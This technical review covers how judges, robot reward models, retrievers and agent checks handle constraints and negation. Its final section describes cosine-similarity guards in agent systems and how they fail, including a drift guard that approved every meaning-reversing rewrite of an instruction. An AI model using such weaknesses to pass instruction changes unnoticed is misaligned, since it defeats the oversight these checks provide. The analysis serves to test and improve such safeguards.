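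Prompts that forbid something cause a more basic failure. For "a street with no cars", a language model may write the question "Are there cars?", and a method that always expects "yes" then penalises an image that correctly has none. Ramos and colleagues tested this on a benchmark in which the judge picks the right one of four captions for a photograph, and many of the captions are negated. The method that averages probabilities of "yes" was right 19.1% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. VQAScore, which uses one question that includes the word "no", was right 84.7% of the time.

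Their remedy is to have the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and to score how well the answers agree. If $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the two probabilities of "yes", and "no" takes up the rest, the agreement is

$$a = p_v\,p_t + (1-p_v)(1-p_t).$$

Suppose the street is empty and both probabilities are 0.05. A method that scores the image by the probability of "yes" gives it 0.05, while scoring by agreement gives it $0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905$. The agreement rule raised accuracy on the benchmark from 19.1% to 88.3%. LCSE handles negation similarly, by replacing the probability of a forbidden object with its complement. However, because the same model gives both answers, a mistake it makes about both the caption and the image will look like agreement.

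DEPICT, the complete method, averages this agreement with VQAScore. On GenAI-Bench, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.720, compared with 0.698 for VQAScore alone and 0.168 for CLIPScore. On Winoground, it scored one point below VQAScore. The choice of vision-language model made a larger difference. Replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3.5-27B raised VQAScore's Winoground score from 46.0% to 75.5% without changing the method. People score 85.5% on the same benchmark.

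### Image graders in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly use generative judges, often with a checklist. *WeGenBench* (2026) turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions in seven categories and adds a second judge that reasons about the whole prompt. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) shows a judge the prompt, a checklist and two images, and asks which image better satisfies the constraints. It tells the judge to ignore beauty and to declare a tie when the evidence is insufficient. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), a vision-language model judges prompt following and other aspects of quality.

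These judges can be good at detecting forbidden content when the question names it. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a vision-language model and human annotators agreed on whether an unwanted concept was absent for 91% of 120 images. That figure would be less impressive if nearly all the images lacked the concept. The model's ratings of how well an image matched its whole prompt had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings.

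CLIPScore remains in use, though usually with other measures. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) reports it alongside VQAScore and a cross-encoder, on the grounds that CLIP often misses fine-grained errors. *ODC* (2026) describes a method that generates an image, produces a corrected version and can then keep whichever has the higher CLIP score for the prompt. This selection rule ensures that the result never scores lower on CLIP than the first image, but it would do so even if CLIP ignored half the prompt. The evaluation also includes other evidence, including twelve experts' judgements on 50 prompts.

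### Making failures out of successful robot recordings

Robots trained by reinforcement learning try a task many times and learn to repeat whatever earns a high reward. A reward model can supply that reward by scoring a recording of each attempt against the command. But large collections of robot recordings, such as Open X-Embodiment with its about one million demonstrations, contain mostly successes, so a model that gave every recording the highest score would fit that data almost perfectly.

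Developers therefore have to create examples of failure. The easiest way is to pair a recording with a command from an unrelated task. For example, they can pair a video of a robot putting a mug in a sink with the command "fold the towel". The video has no towel in it, so the model can reject the pair by its topic alone.

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses replacement commands that are moderately similar to the original. Commands that are too different make the task too easy, while commands that are too similar may not be wrong, since two tasks can begin with the same movement. The method therefore treats some of the replaced pairs as unlabelled rather than wrong, which seems to help. On simulated tasks that differed from those in training, robots succeeded 31% of the time, averaged over four sets of tasks, when the reward used no replaced pairs. The average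 was 32% when replaced pairs were added and all treated as wrong, and 41% with the complete method, which also discourages overconfident scores.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates near misses more deliberately. A vision-language model first describes a successful recording in detail. Language models then write other commands that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all, and a final check discards examples whose score does not fit. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper. It gets no credit for "clean the pot on the stove", even though the pot and the stove are both in view.

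They also cut successful recordings short and kept the original command. These videos still show the right objects and the right task, so the model can't reject them by topic. It has to detect that the job is unfinished, although it might also learn to recognise videos that stop mid-movement.

The scores form a five-point scale:

1. no progress towards the goal;
2. a small but insufficient change;
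3. good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements violated;
4. near completion, with a single minor requirement missed;
5. every requirement met.

Level 4 is reserved for near misses. A model trained only on success and failure has to put an almost perfect attempt in the same class as one where the robot never moved. In simulations, robots also learned faster when a reward model scored them on a five-point scale than when it gave only a yes or no.

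Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 scored examples to make RoboReward 4B and 8B. On a test set of 2,831 examples, all checked by people, RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.665 points on the five-point scale, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.811. The original 8B version of Qwen3-VL has the same architecture as RoboReward 8B but had an error of 0.892, so the improvement must come from the new training data.

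The next table shows how different data affected the 4B model. RoboArena is a collection of real robot attempts, both successful and failed, that people scored.

| Training data | Error, whole test | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus counterfactual commands | 1.075 | 0.813 |
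| The same, plus shortened recordings | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without manufactured failures made the model considerably worse on the full test than it was before, presumably because nearly all the demonstrations had the top score. Adding counterfactual commands brought the model roughly back to its original performance, and adding the shortened recordings raised it above that level.

However, training on manufactured failures made no difference on RoboArena's real attempts. Lee and colleagues infer that a model cannot learn to judge other types of robot from RoboArena, which uses only one. But most of the failures in the rest of the test were made with the same two methods as those in the training data, which gives a model trained on such failures an advantage. The ablation therefore cannot show how well the training would carry over to natural failures on other robots.

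Their experiment with a real robot arm gives some evidence that it does carry over. The arm initially put a toy monkey on a towel in 5% of trials. After reinforcement learning with rewards from RoboReward 8B, it succeeded in 50%, compared with 75% when a person supplied the rewards and 10% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, did. For opening a drawer, success rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward, 90% with a person and 45% with the Google model. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

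RoboReward could still miss the difference that counterfactual commands were meant to teach it. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used the 4B version of RoboReward to train a different arm in a new setting. It often gave the maximum score when the robot did an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% with their own reward model.

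### Learning from failed attempts

That model, Robometer, learns partly by comparing two recordings for the same command. The worse recording can be a real failure, a recording of another task, or a successful recording partly played in reverse, so that the robot seems to undo its work. Failed attempts are hard to score frame by frame, but a comparison only requires knowing which recording is better.

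Liang and colleagues measured how well each version of Robometer ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. With no comparisons in training, Robometer scored 0.31 on recordings from new settings. Adding comparisons without real failures raised the score to 0.54, and including real failures raised it to 0.64. When they replaced the pretrained vision-language model with a much smaller network but kept the training objectives and the failures, the score fell to 0.01. Good negative examples were therefore of little use without a capable model. The experiment does not show how much recordings of other tasks and reversed recordings each contributed.

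Real failures take a lot of effort to collect, so *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four sources of failures. In the most laborious, an operator guides the arm through a mistake by hand, resets the objects and replays the movement on camera. The others are attempts by an existing robot policy, videos of people failing at the task with their own hands, and failures in a simulated copy of the scene. Every attempt has a label from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In the simulation, for example, touching the object, gripping it, lifting it, aligning it and finishing the task are each worth 0.2.

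Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on each source and tested it on 250 attempts by two other robot policies. With five examples per task, every source helped. Guided failures helped most, and human videos improved the ranking of attempts more than the robot's own failures did. Another reward model, which used GPT-4o and received the examples only in its prompt, barely changed.

More data did not always help. Fine-tuning the reward model on ten of the robot's own attempts per task worked as well as using five guided failures, but using twenty attempts made it worse than no fine-tuning. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task and hurt at 25 to 30. The larger sets also came with longer training, so the cause could be overtraining rather than the examples themselves.

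They then used the reward models to train a robot on three tasks. The robot succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer and in 60% to 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. The version fine-tuned on guided failures did best, but each average covers only 60 trials, so the differences between the fine-tuned versions could be due to chance. The robot also received a human label of success or failure for each attempt, so the reward model was never its only source of feedback.

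In the cup-stacking task, the original Robometer seems to have relied on a shortcut. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and it predicted about 50% progress before the robot had moved anything. Training with these rewards lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. In a pouring task, the original Robometer scored a failed attempt 0.77 because the cup had moved in the right way, while a person scored it 0.4. However, none of the four sources changes the command. They can be used to train a model to recognise a badly executed task, but it is a separate question whether they would also help it detect when the robot has skilfully done something slightly different from what the user asked.

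Test scores only loosely predicted how much the robot learned. In their simulations, Lee and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the robot's eventual success. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task on a real robot, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that success had a correlation of 0.40 with the score for ranking attempts and 0.24 with AUROC. With so few cases, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The tests did identify the one reward model that was plainly broken, the original Robometer on the cups.

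## Search models given explicit constraints

Search engine users often state what they don't want, such as when they ask for science-fiction films from 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. A page about *Avengers: Endgame* would be a near miss. Many search engines rely on dense retrievers, which are contrastively trained dual encoders for queries and documents. A dense retriever computes the document vectors in advance, so it only has to encode the query for each search. Some systems then pass the top results to a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and the documents together.

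### Random and mined negatives

Dense retrievers usually train with InfoNCE and negatives from the same batch. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) traces this method to Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short email replies, so it has the same origin as the dialogue evaluators. *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022) describes these negatives as simple and says they teach a model to tell topics apart.

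Developers therefore also mine hard negatives by searching the collection for passages that resemble a right answer. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes a retriever trained with passages that lack the answer but rank highly for the question under BM25, a standard word-matching formula. Adding one such passage per question improved the results substantially, but adding a second did not help further. A later method, ANCE, uses the retriever itself to find negatives. *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (2021) explains that ANCE re-encodes the whole collection every 10,000 training steps to keep these negatives up to date.

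Training on mined negatives can make a retriever worse. In *RocketQA* (2020), a retriever trained with unfiltered mined negatives scored 26.03 on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries, compared with 32.39 for one trained with in-batch negatives. Some of the mined passages probably answered the question but hadn't been labelled as answers.

*Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) points out that mined negatives are likely to share the question's topic and so push the model to learn finer features. However, those features need not include compliance with a constraint. For the question "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?", a mined negative might describe the tower's height, which doesn't answer the question but breaks no stated condition, because the question contains none. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that MS MARCO has very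 few queries with negation, so mining it will seldom produce a negative that violates a "not" in the query.

### Tests with negations and exclusions

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, tested search models on 2,556 pairs of passages that differ by a negation. In one pair, the first passage says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that steel replaced nickel throughout both countries. Crowdworkers wrote a query for each passage, such as "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?", without using any word that appeared in only one of the two passages. A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct passage first for both queries, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

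None of the dual encoders in the 2023 study exceeded 12%. Van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the test two years later with newer models. The table combines results from both studies.

| Model | Type | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Best dual encoder, 2023 study | Dual encoder | 11.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dual encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Dual encoder | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B, best cross-encoder in 2023 study | Cross-encoder | 50.6% |
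| Jina reranker v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Generative reranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Generative reranker | 77.3% |

People found the task easy. Three annotators each ranked ten sampled pairs without a mistake.

A model can score below 25% without getting negation backwards. Weller and colleagues found that dual encoders gave the two passages almost identical vectors and usually ranked the same passage first for both queries. CLIP often failed in the same way when two images were nearly alike. Reversed rankings, with both queries wrong, were less common, but one dual encoder, RocketQA, reversed about 20% of pairs and got fewer than 10% right. A model with no information about the negation should reverse pairs as often as it gets them right, so RocketQA may have leaned slightly towards the wrong passage.

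In *ExcluIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the constraint in the query instead. They took pairs of related documents and had ChatGPT write queries that ask for information from one document and exclude information from the other. Human workers checked and corrected 3,452 of these queries. Guessing would rank the wanted document above the excluded one half the time. Dual encoders did so 54% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and its training data, and BM25 did so 53% of the time.

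Zhang and colleagues then added 70,293 exclusion queries to the training data. This raised the scores of dense retrievers by only about five points on average, compared with about 18 points for generative retrievers, which produce a document's title or another identifier word by word. A generative retriever can refer back to each word of the query as it writes, while a dense retriever has to compress the exclusion into the query's vector. Zhang and colleagues argue that this vector cannot reliably stay close to the wanted document and far from a similar excluded one.

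### FollowIR and p-MRR

NevIR and ExcluIR test short queries with one constraint. *FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the longer instructions that professional assessors follow to decide which documents are relevant to a query. Annotators narrowed the instructions for 104 queries so that about half of the relevant documents no longer qualified. A model ranks the documents once with the original instruction and once with the narrowed one. If it follows the change, the documents that no longer qualify should move down.

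Weller and colleagues measure this movement with a score called p-MRR. Suppose that a document's rank is $R_{\text{old}}$ with the original instruction and $R_{\text{new}}$ with the narrower one. For each document that no longer qualifies,

$$\text{p-MRR} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} - 1 & \text{if the document moves up,}\\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{R_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{new}}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

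The score is then averaged over the affected documents for each query, and over queries. For example, one FollowIR query asks how the Channel Tunnel has affected the British economy and way of life. Imagine that the narrower instruction rules out documents about tourism, that documents B and D are about tourism, and that a model produces these rankings:

| Rank | Original instruction | Narrower instruction |
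|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | **B** | C |
| 3 | C | **D** |
| 4 | **D** | **B** |

Document B falls from second to fourth and scores $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. Document D rises from fourth to third, which is the wrong direction, and scores $3/4 - 1 = -0.25$. The average is 0.125, or 12.5 on the scale from −100 to 100 used in published results. A model scores zero if the instruction doesn't change its rankings, and averages zero if it shuffles them at random.

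Moves near the top count more. Falling from first to second scores 50, while falling from 99th to 100th scores 1. A model would get a p-MRR of 10 if every affected document fell from ninth to tenth. The score measures only movement, so a model can have a positive p-MRR while ranking violating documents above compliant ones. For this reason, Weller and colleagues also report ordinary measures of ranking quality.

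In 2024, most dense retrievers had negative scores. Contriever scored −3.8 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large −2.7, so when the instruction was narrowed, documents that had become irrelevant tended to move slightly up the ranking. GritLM-7B scored about zero. The best results came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model without retrieval training. It scored 10.1, and 12.2 after fine-tuning on about 1,800 examples with long instructions. Weller and colleagues used it as a reranker by comparing its probabilities of answering "true" and "false", much as VQAScore uses the probability of "yes".

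The weaker models seemed to treat instructions as extra search terms. They did better with a few keywords from an instruction than with its full text. This could explain the negative scores, because an instruction that rules out documents about tourism also adds the word "tourism" to the query.

### Documents that fit the query but fail the instruction

In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained a dual encoder on nearly 500,000 examples with instructions, which they built from MS MARCO. Their key addition was the instruction negative, a document that fits the query but fails the instruction. For example, if the query is about the Channel Tunnel's effect on the economy and the instruction is to accept only measured effects, a forecast from before the tunnel opened would be an instruction negative. Promptriever improved p-MRR on FollowIR by 14.3 points and ordinary ranking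 quality by 3.1. A dual encoder can therefore learn to respond to instructions if its training includes suitable instruction negatives.

The ability did not carry over well to NevIR, where two versions of Promptriever got 18.1% and 19.7% of pairs right. RepLlama, a dual encoder trained on MS MARCO without instruction negatives, got 13.0%, but it was built on a different language model, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

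Training with instruction negatives also has a flaw. If a document is always wrong for a query in training, the model can learn to give it a low score for that query, whatever the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval* by using each pair of documents twice. They give a language model the query, the relevant document and an instruction negative, and ask it for a second instruction that makes the negative relevant and the relevant document a negative. In the tunnel example, the second instruction might accept only forecasts.

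The arithmetic used earlier for captions and images shows why this should work. Let $x$ be the query with the original instruction, $x'$ the query with the reversed one, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ the two documents. The model's score gaps in favour of the right document are

$$s(x,D^+)-s(x,D^-) = 2m+2b, \qquad s(x',D^-)-s(x',D^+) = 2m-2b,$$

where $b$ is a fixed preference for $D^+$ and $m$ is a preference for the right pairing. With instruction negatives alone, the model can widen the first gap by raising either $b$ or $m$. With both views, raising $b$ narrows the second gap by as much as it widens the first, and for any given $m$ the combined loss from these two comparisons is lowest when $b$ is zero.

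Zeng and colleagues trained two dual encoders, one with 305 million parameters and a stronger one. "General score" in the table is the average of FollowIR's ordinary ranking measures.

| Training data | p-MRR, 305M encoder | General score | p-MRR, second encoder | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever examples with instructions (480,000) | 5.21 | 21.33 | 9.40 | 22.26 |
| Half replaced by reversed versions (480,000) | 7.57 | 19.73 | 11.47 | 19.76 |
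| Examples with and without instructions (880,000) | 5.27 | 20.85 | 8.84 | 20.69 |
| Original and reversed instructions (880,000) | 8.30 | 21.38 | 13.92 | 20.99 |

The rise from 5.21 to 7.57 is a 45% gain, but the effect is still small. A score of 5.21 corresponds to every affected document slipping from about 18th place to 19th, and 7.57 to a slip from about 12th to 13th. The best result, 13.92, corresponds to a slip from about sixth to seventh. That is slightly above the 12.2 of the fine-tuned Mistral reranker from 2024, and the dual encoder takes much less compute to run.

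The 45% gain also came with a lower general score. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to less varied data, since half of the examples reused the other half's queries and documents. The larger dual-view set removed the loss for the 305-million-parameter encoder, but the second encoder's general score stayed 1.3 points below its best.

Another of their tests uses instructions about a document's length, which are closer to the format constraints in requests to a chatbot. The 305-million-parameter encoder had a p-MRR of 4.1 on this test after training on the original instructions. Adding examples without instructions lowered the score to −23.2, while adding reversed instructions raised it to 31.9. Zeng and colleagues conclude that ordinary search data, which reward only matching the query, can outweigh the training signal from instructions. If so, a developer who adds a small set of constraint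 examples to a large collection of ordinary pairs cannot expect the model to keep what it learned from them.

### The cost to ordinary search

Fine-tuning on negation can damage a retriever much more. Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned the best dual encoder from the original NevIR study on NevIR's training pairs. Its accuracy rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, but its score on MS MARCO fell to 0.06. The score is the average of $1/\text{rank}$ for the first relevant result, with results outside the top ten counted as zero. The model had stopped matching exact names and returned documents about other famous people.

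Much of this damage was avoidable. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the point in training with the best average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores, instead of the best NevIR score alone, accuracy on NevIR was 48.9% and the MS MARCO score was 0.20. For MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder, the same rule raised the MS MARCO score from 0.16 to 0.30 without lowering accuracy on NevIR.

They also tested whether training on one kind of negation helps with another. Neither the dual encoder nor Mistral-7B, used as a reranker, improved on ExcluIR after fine-tuning on NevIR, or on NevIR after fine-tuning on ExcluIR. Only MonoT5-base improved in both directions. Training on both datasets brought every model close to its best result on each, so most of these models seem to need examples of both kinds of negation.

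Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that retrieval generalizes less well after such training because each text is represented by a single vector. They trained four dual encoders on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of questions with answer passages. They also trained a second version of each, with near misses in about 19% of the training examples. Each near miss contained a negation, a change of word order or a reversed spatial relation. The table shows ranking quality on NanoBEIR, a set of small search benchmarks that neither version was trained on.

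| Encoder | Ordinary training | With near misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

In return, the encoders gave lower similarity scores to pairs of sentences that differed by a negation or a spatial relation. The improvement was less clear for word order and swapped properties.

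Their argument adapts the proof in *Is CLIP ideal?* to text. A search model has to place a text close to other texts about the same things. If the text combines two elements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the best vector of length one for this purpose is roughly their normalised sum:

$$e(x_1x_2) \approx \frac{e(x_1)+e(x_2)}{\lVert e(x_1)+e(x_2)\rVert}.$$

Word vectors add up to the same sum in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up together in the embedding space. Separating them uses some of the space that the model needs for grouping texts by topic. NegCLIP's loss of accuracy on ImageNet looks like the same trade-off in images.

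The experiment shows a real drop in general score but does not establish that the single vector causes it. In each added example, the positive was an exact copy of the original sentence. The two already had a cosine of 1, so the model could improve only by pushing other sentences away, including a near miss with almost the same words. It could do that by penalising shared words, which would hurt ordinary search. Using rewordings as positives would have discouraged this. Training also lasted only about four minutes per model. The encoder with the longest vectors had the largest drop, which is hard to explain by a lack of room in the vector. Zeng and colleagues' larger dual-view set improved p-MRR on the 305-million-parameter encoder without lowering its general score, although it tests different constraints.

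However, a fixed number of vector dimensions limits which documents a query can return together. Suppose four documents, A, B, C and D, lie in that order around a circle, and each query is a point on the same circle. The two documents closest to a query are always neighbours, so a query can return A and B, or B and C, but never A and C ahead of the other two. In three dimensions, the documents can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where queries can return any of the six pairs.

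*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) develops this kind of limit and introduces LIMIT, a dataset of simple queries that call for many different combinations of documents. Even on a version with 46 documents, results depended heavily on vector length. The models included some trained on instructions and some with hard negatives. Training on examples made the same way as LIMIT did not help much, so unfamiliar wording does not explain the difficulty. The limit applies less directly to a judge that scores one response at a time, but instructions that combine many constraints can also call for many different sets of acceptable responses.

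### Scoring topic and constraint separately

If one vector comparison cannot handle both topic and constraint well, a developer can use it for the topic and score the constraint separately. Ralev and colleagues compared several small models that take as input the grid of similarities between each query word and each document word. MaxSim, the best-known way to use this grid, finds the best match for each query word and averages the results. It improved ordinary search but gave near misses almost the same score as identical sentences. In the two sentences about the dog and the man, for example, every word in one has a match in the other. A small transformer that reads the whole grid separated near misses much better, though its training data and the test's near misses came from the same process.

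E-SENS, which Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, propose, needs no training at all. A language model extracts the part of the query that names what the user wants to avoid. From a request for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport", it extracts "Dayton International Airport". The method then subtracts each document's similarity to this phrase, $q_{\text{trap}}$, from its similarity to the full query $q$:

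$$S(d) = s(d,q) - \beta\, s(d,q_{\text{trap}}).$$

The table shows results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on ExcluIR, searching all 90,406 documents.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Wanted document in top five | Excluded document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 54.4% |
| 0.6 | 92.8% | 15.1% |
| 1.0 | 83.1% | 3.5% |

A moderate penalty removes most of the violations with little downside. Kim and colleagues also tried an even simpler change, deleting the exclusion from the query and applying no penalty. The excluded document then appeared in the top five 34.6% of the time, down from 88.6%, and the wanted document still appeared 93.3% of the time. Naming the unwanted thing had evidently made it more likely to appear in the results.

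This works partly because ExcluIR's excluded documents are usually about a different person, place or work, so the exclusion can be treated as a second question about topic. On 323 queries from another benchmark, BoolQuestions, a penalty of 0.6 left the violating passage in the top five 87.0% of the time, compared with 15.1% on ExcluIR. The gap is large, although the BoolQuestions collection has only 646 passages, which makes violations harder to push out of the top five. The penalty can also demote a good document that mentions the excluded thing in passing, such as a page about a film that lists an excluded actor.

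Yin, Tang and Du (2026), in *CoDeR*, train a second dual encoder to score the constraint. Its training examples pair a query with a document that satisfies the constraint and another on the same topic that violates it. The first examples use antonyms from a dictionary database, and later ones come from NevIR and ExcluIR. One version of CoDeR finds candidates with an ordinary encoder, discards those whose constraint score $s_C$ is below a threshold, and ranks the rest by

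$$\alpha\, s_T(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\, s_C(q,d),$$

where $s_T$ is the topic score and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Another version also lets the constraint encoder find candidates of its own.

On ExcluIR, the ordinary encoder, BGE, put a violating document in the top two for 96.1% of queries, and CoDeR reduced this to 45.0%. On NevIR, the share fell only from 36.8% to 28.5%. The test queries were new, but both benchmarks also supplied training data, so these results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar constraints. Reordering BGE's ExcluIR results with a standard reranker barely moved the first violating document, whose average rank went from 1.75 to 1.79.

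These figures measure violations, which a system can also reduce by ranking badly. On one of Yin and colleagues' test sets, replacing the trained constraint encoder with a small general-purpose one lowered the share of queries with a violation in the top two results from 48.1% to 33.3%. On NevIR, CoDeR ranked the right document in the top five 81.7% of the time, compared with 85.9% for BGE.

Yin and colleagues report that CoDeR largely preserves ordinary search quality, but they set the threshold at 0.9 for ordinary benchmarks and 0.3 for those with constraints. On two of the six ordinary benchmarks, the version with a threshold matched BGE to two decimal places on both measures, which suggests that the constraint score had no effect on the rankings there. A search engine would have to identify the kind of query before choosing a threshold, and developers who use a fixed cosine threshold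 as a safety check face the same difficulty.

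## Similarity thresholds used as checks in agent systems

Developers of AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in several steps, often add checks that take little compute between the steps. A common check uses an embedding model (a dual encoder for text) to test whether the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings is above a fixed threshold. Some of these checks only need to establish that two texts share a topic, while others need to establish that a rewritten instruction still means the same or that an old answer fits a new question.

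### Flagging off-topic prompts

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built a guardrail for chatbots with a narrow purpose, where topic is the right thing to check. A chatbot for healthcare policy questions, for example, should decline to write a Python program. The guardrail estimates the probability that a user's prompt is off topic given the system prompt, in which the developer describes the chatbot's job.

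Developers have no real prompts to train on before a chatbot launches, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write system prompts for many fields, each with on-topic and off-topic user prompts. They used random seed words to add variety and also asked for awkward cases, such as very short prompts and prompts in other languages. This produced more than two million pairs of system and user prompts, half of them off topic, but the experiments mainly used a much smaller subset.

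They trained two small classifiers on yes-or-no labels: a dual encoder with 33 million parameters and a cross-encoder. They added layers to the dual encoder that let the two prompts' representations interact before the final decision, so it keeps them less separate than CLIP does. The table shows results on 17,201 test pairs. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were off topic, and recall is the share of off-topic prompts that the method flagged.

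| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| Trained dual encoder | 0.99 | 99% | 95% |
| Cosine threshold, no training | 0.89 | 97% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 0.99 | 95% | 99% |

The plain cosine threshold missed more than half of the off-topic prompts. Given its AUROC of 0.89, a stricter threshold would probably have caught many more, but also raised more false alarms. The trained classifiers did about as well as GPT-4o mini and took about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest graphics chip. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the guardrail internally since September 2024.

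GPT-4o also wrote the test prompts, which probably made them easier. On prompts written by Llama 3.1, recall fell to 94% for the cross-encoder and 90% for the dual encoder. Chua and colleagues also report that the dual encoder flagged 99% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, but they paired each request with a random system prompt, so nearly all the requests were off topic as well as harmful. This test therefore doesn't show whether the guardrail would flag a harmful request that is on topic, such as asking a healthcare chatbot how to fake a prescription.

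*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant with a simpler guardrail. It rejects a question whose average cosine similarity with the retrieved passages is below 0.3, and an answer whose average is below 0.5. These thresholds may keep the assistant on the subject of railways, but the paper also says the check on answers helps prevent hallucinations and incorrect reasoning. An answer that gives the wrong speed limit for a stretch of track is still about railways, so its similarity is likely to stay high.

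### Reusing answers to similar questions

A semantic cache avoids running a language model by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. It compares only the two questions, so it doesn't check that the stored answer meets every requirement of the new one. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a similarity threshold of 0.80 gave error rates of 11.4% on chatbot prompts and 34.3% on short search queries. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced these rates to 2.7% and 1.4%, but the share of requests that the cache could answer fell from 99.7% to 36.1% for chatbot prompts and from 85.6% to 10.9% for search queries.

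*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why moving the threshold can't solve this. Let $k$ be the stored question, $q^+$ a new question that the stored answer satisfies and $q^-$ one that it doesn't. If

$$\cos(k,q^-) \ge \cos(k,q^+),$$

then every threshold that accepts $q^+$ also accepts $q^-$. An added constraint easily creates such a case, because it changes the required answer but barely moves the question's vector. "Summarise this article without numbers" may well be closer to "Summarise this article" than a valid rewording is.

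Changed details cause the same problem. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on shopping instructions that varied in item name and price. GPTCache relies on similarity, and every answer it reused was wrong. The paper's own system, GenCache, stores a short program that fills in the new details. It answered over 97% of these requests from the cache, and about 2% of the reused answers were wrong.

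### A drift guard that approved everything

An agent may rewrite its instructions several times during a long task. A drift guard compares the new version with the old one and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a production system's guard, which raised an alarm when the cosine similarity fell below 0.60.

Frias tested the guard on 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning and 15 that preserved it, and the guard approved all 71. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the cosine similarity was 0.9608. All 56 harmful rewrites scored at least 0.832, too high to trigger the alarm.

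A different threshold would hardly have helped. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful rewrites accepted. A guard that approves everything scores 0.50. Even with the threshold that worked best on the test data, this guard scored below 0.58.

The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each type of harmful change from faithful rewrites. Frias's project produced one set of rewrites, and a separate session with no access to the project's texts or code produced the other.

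| Change | Project's own set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

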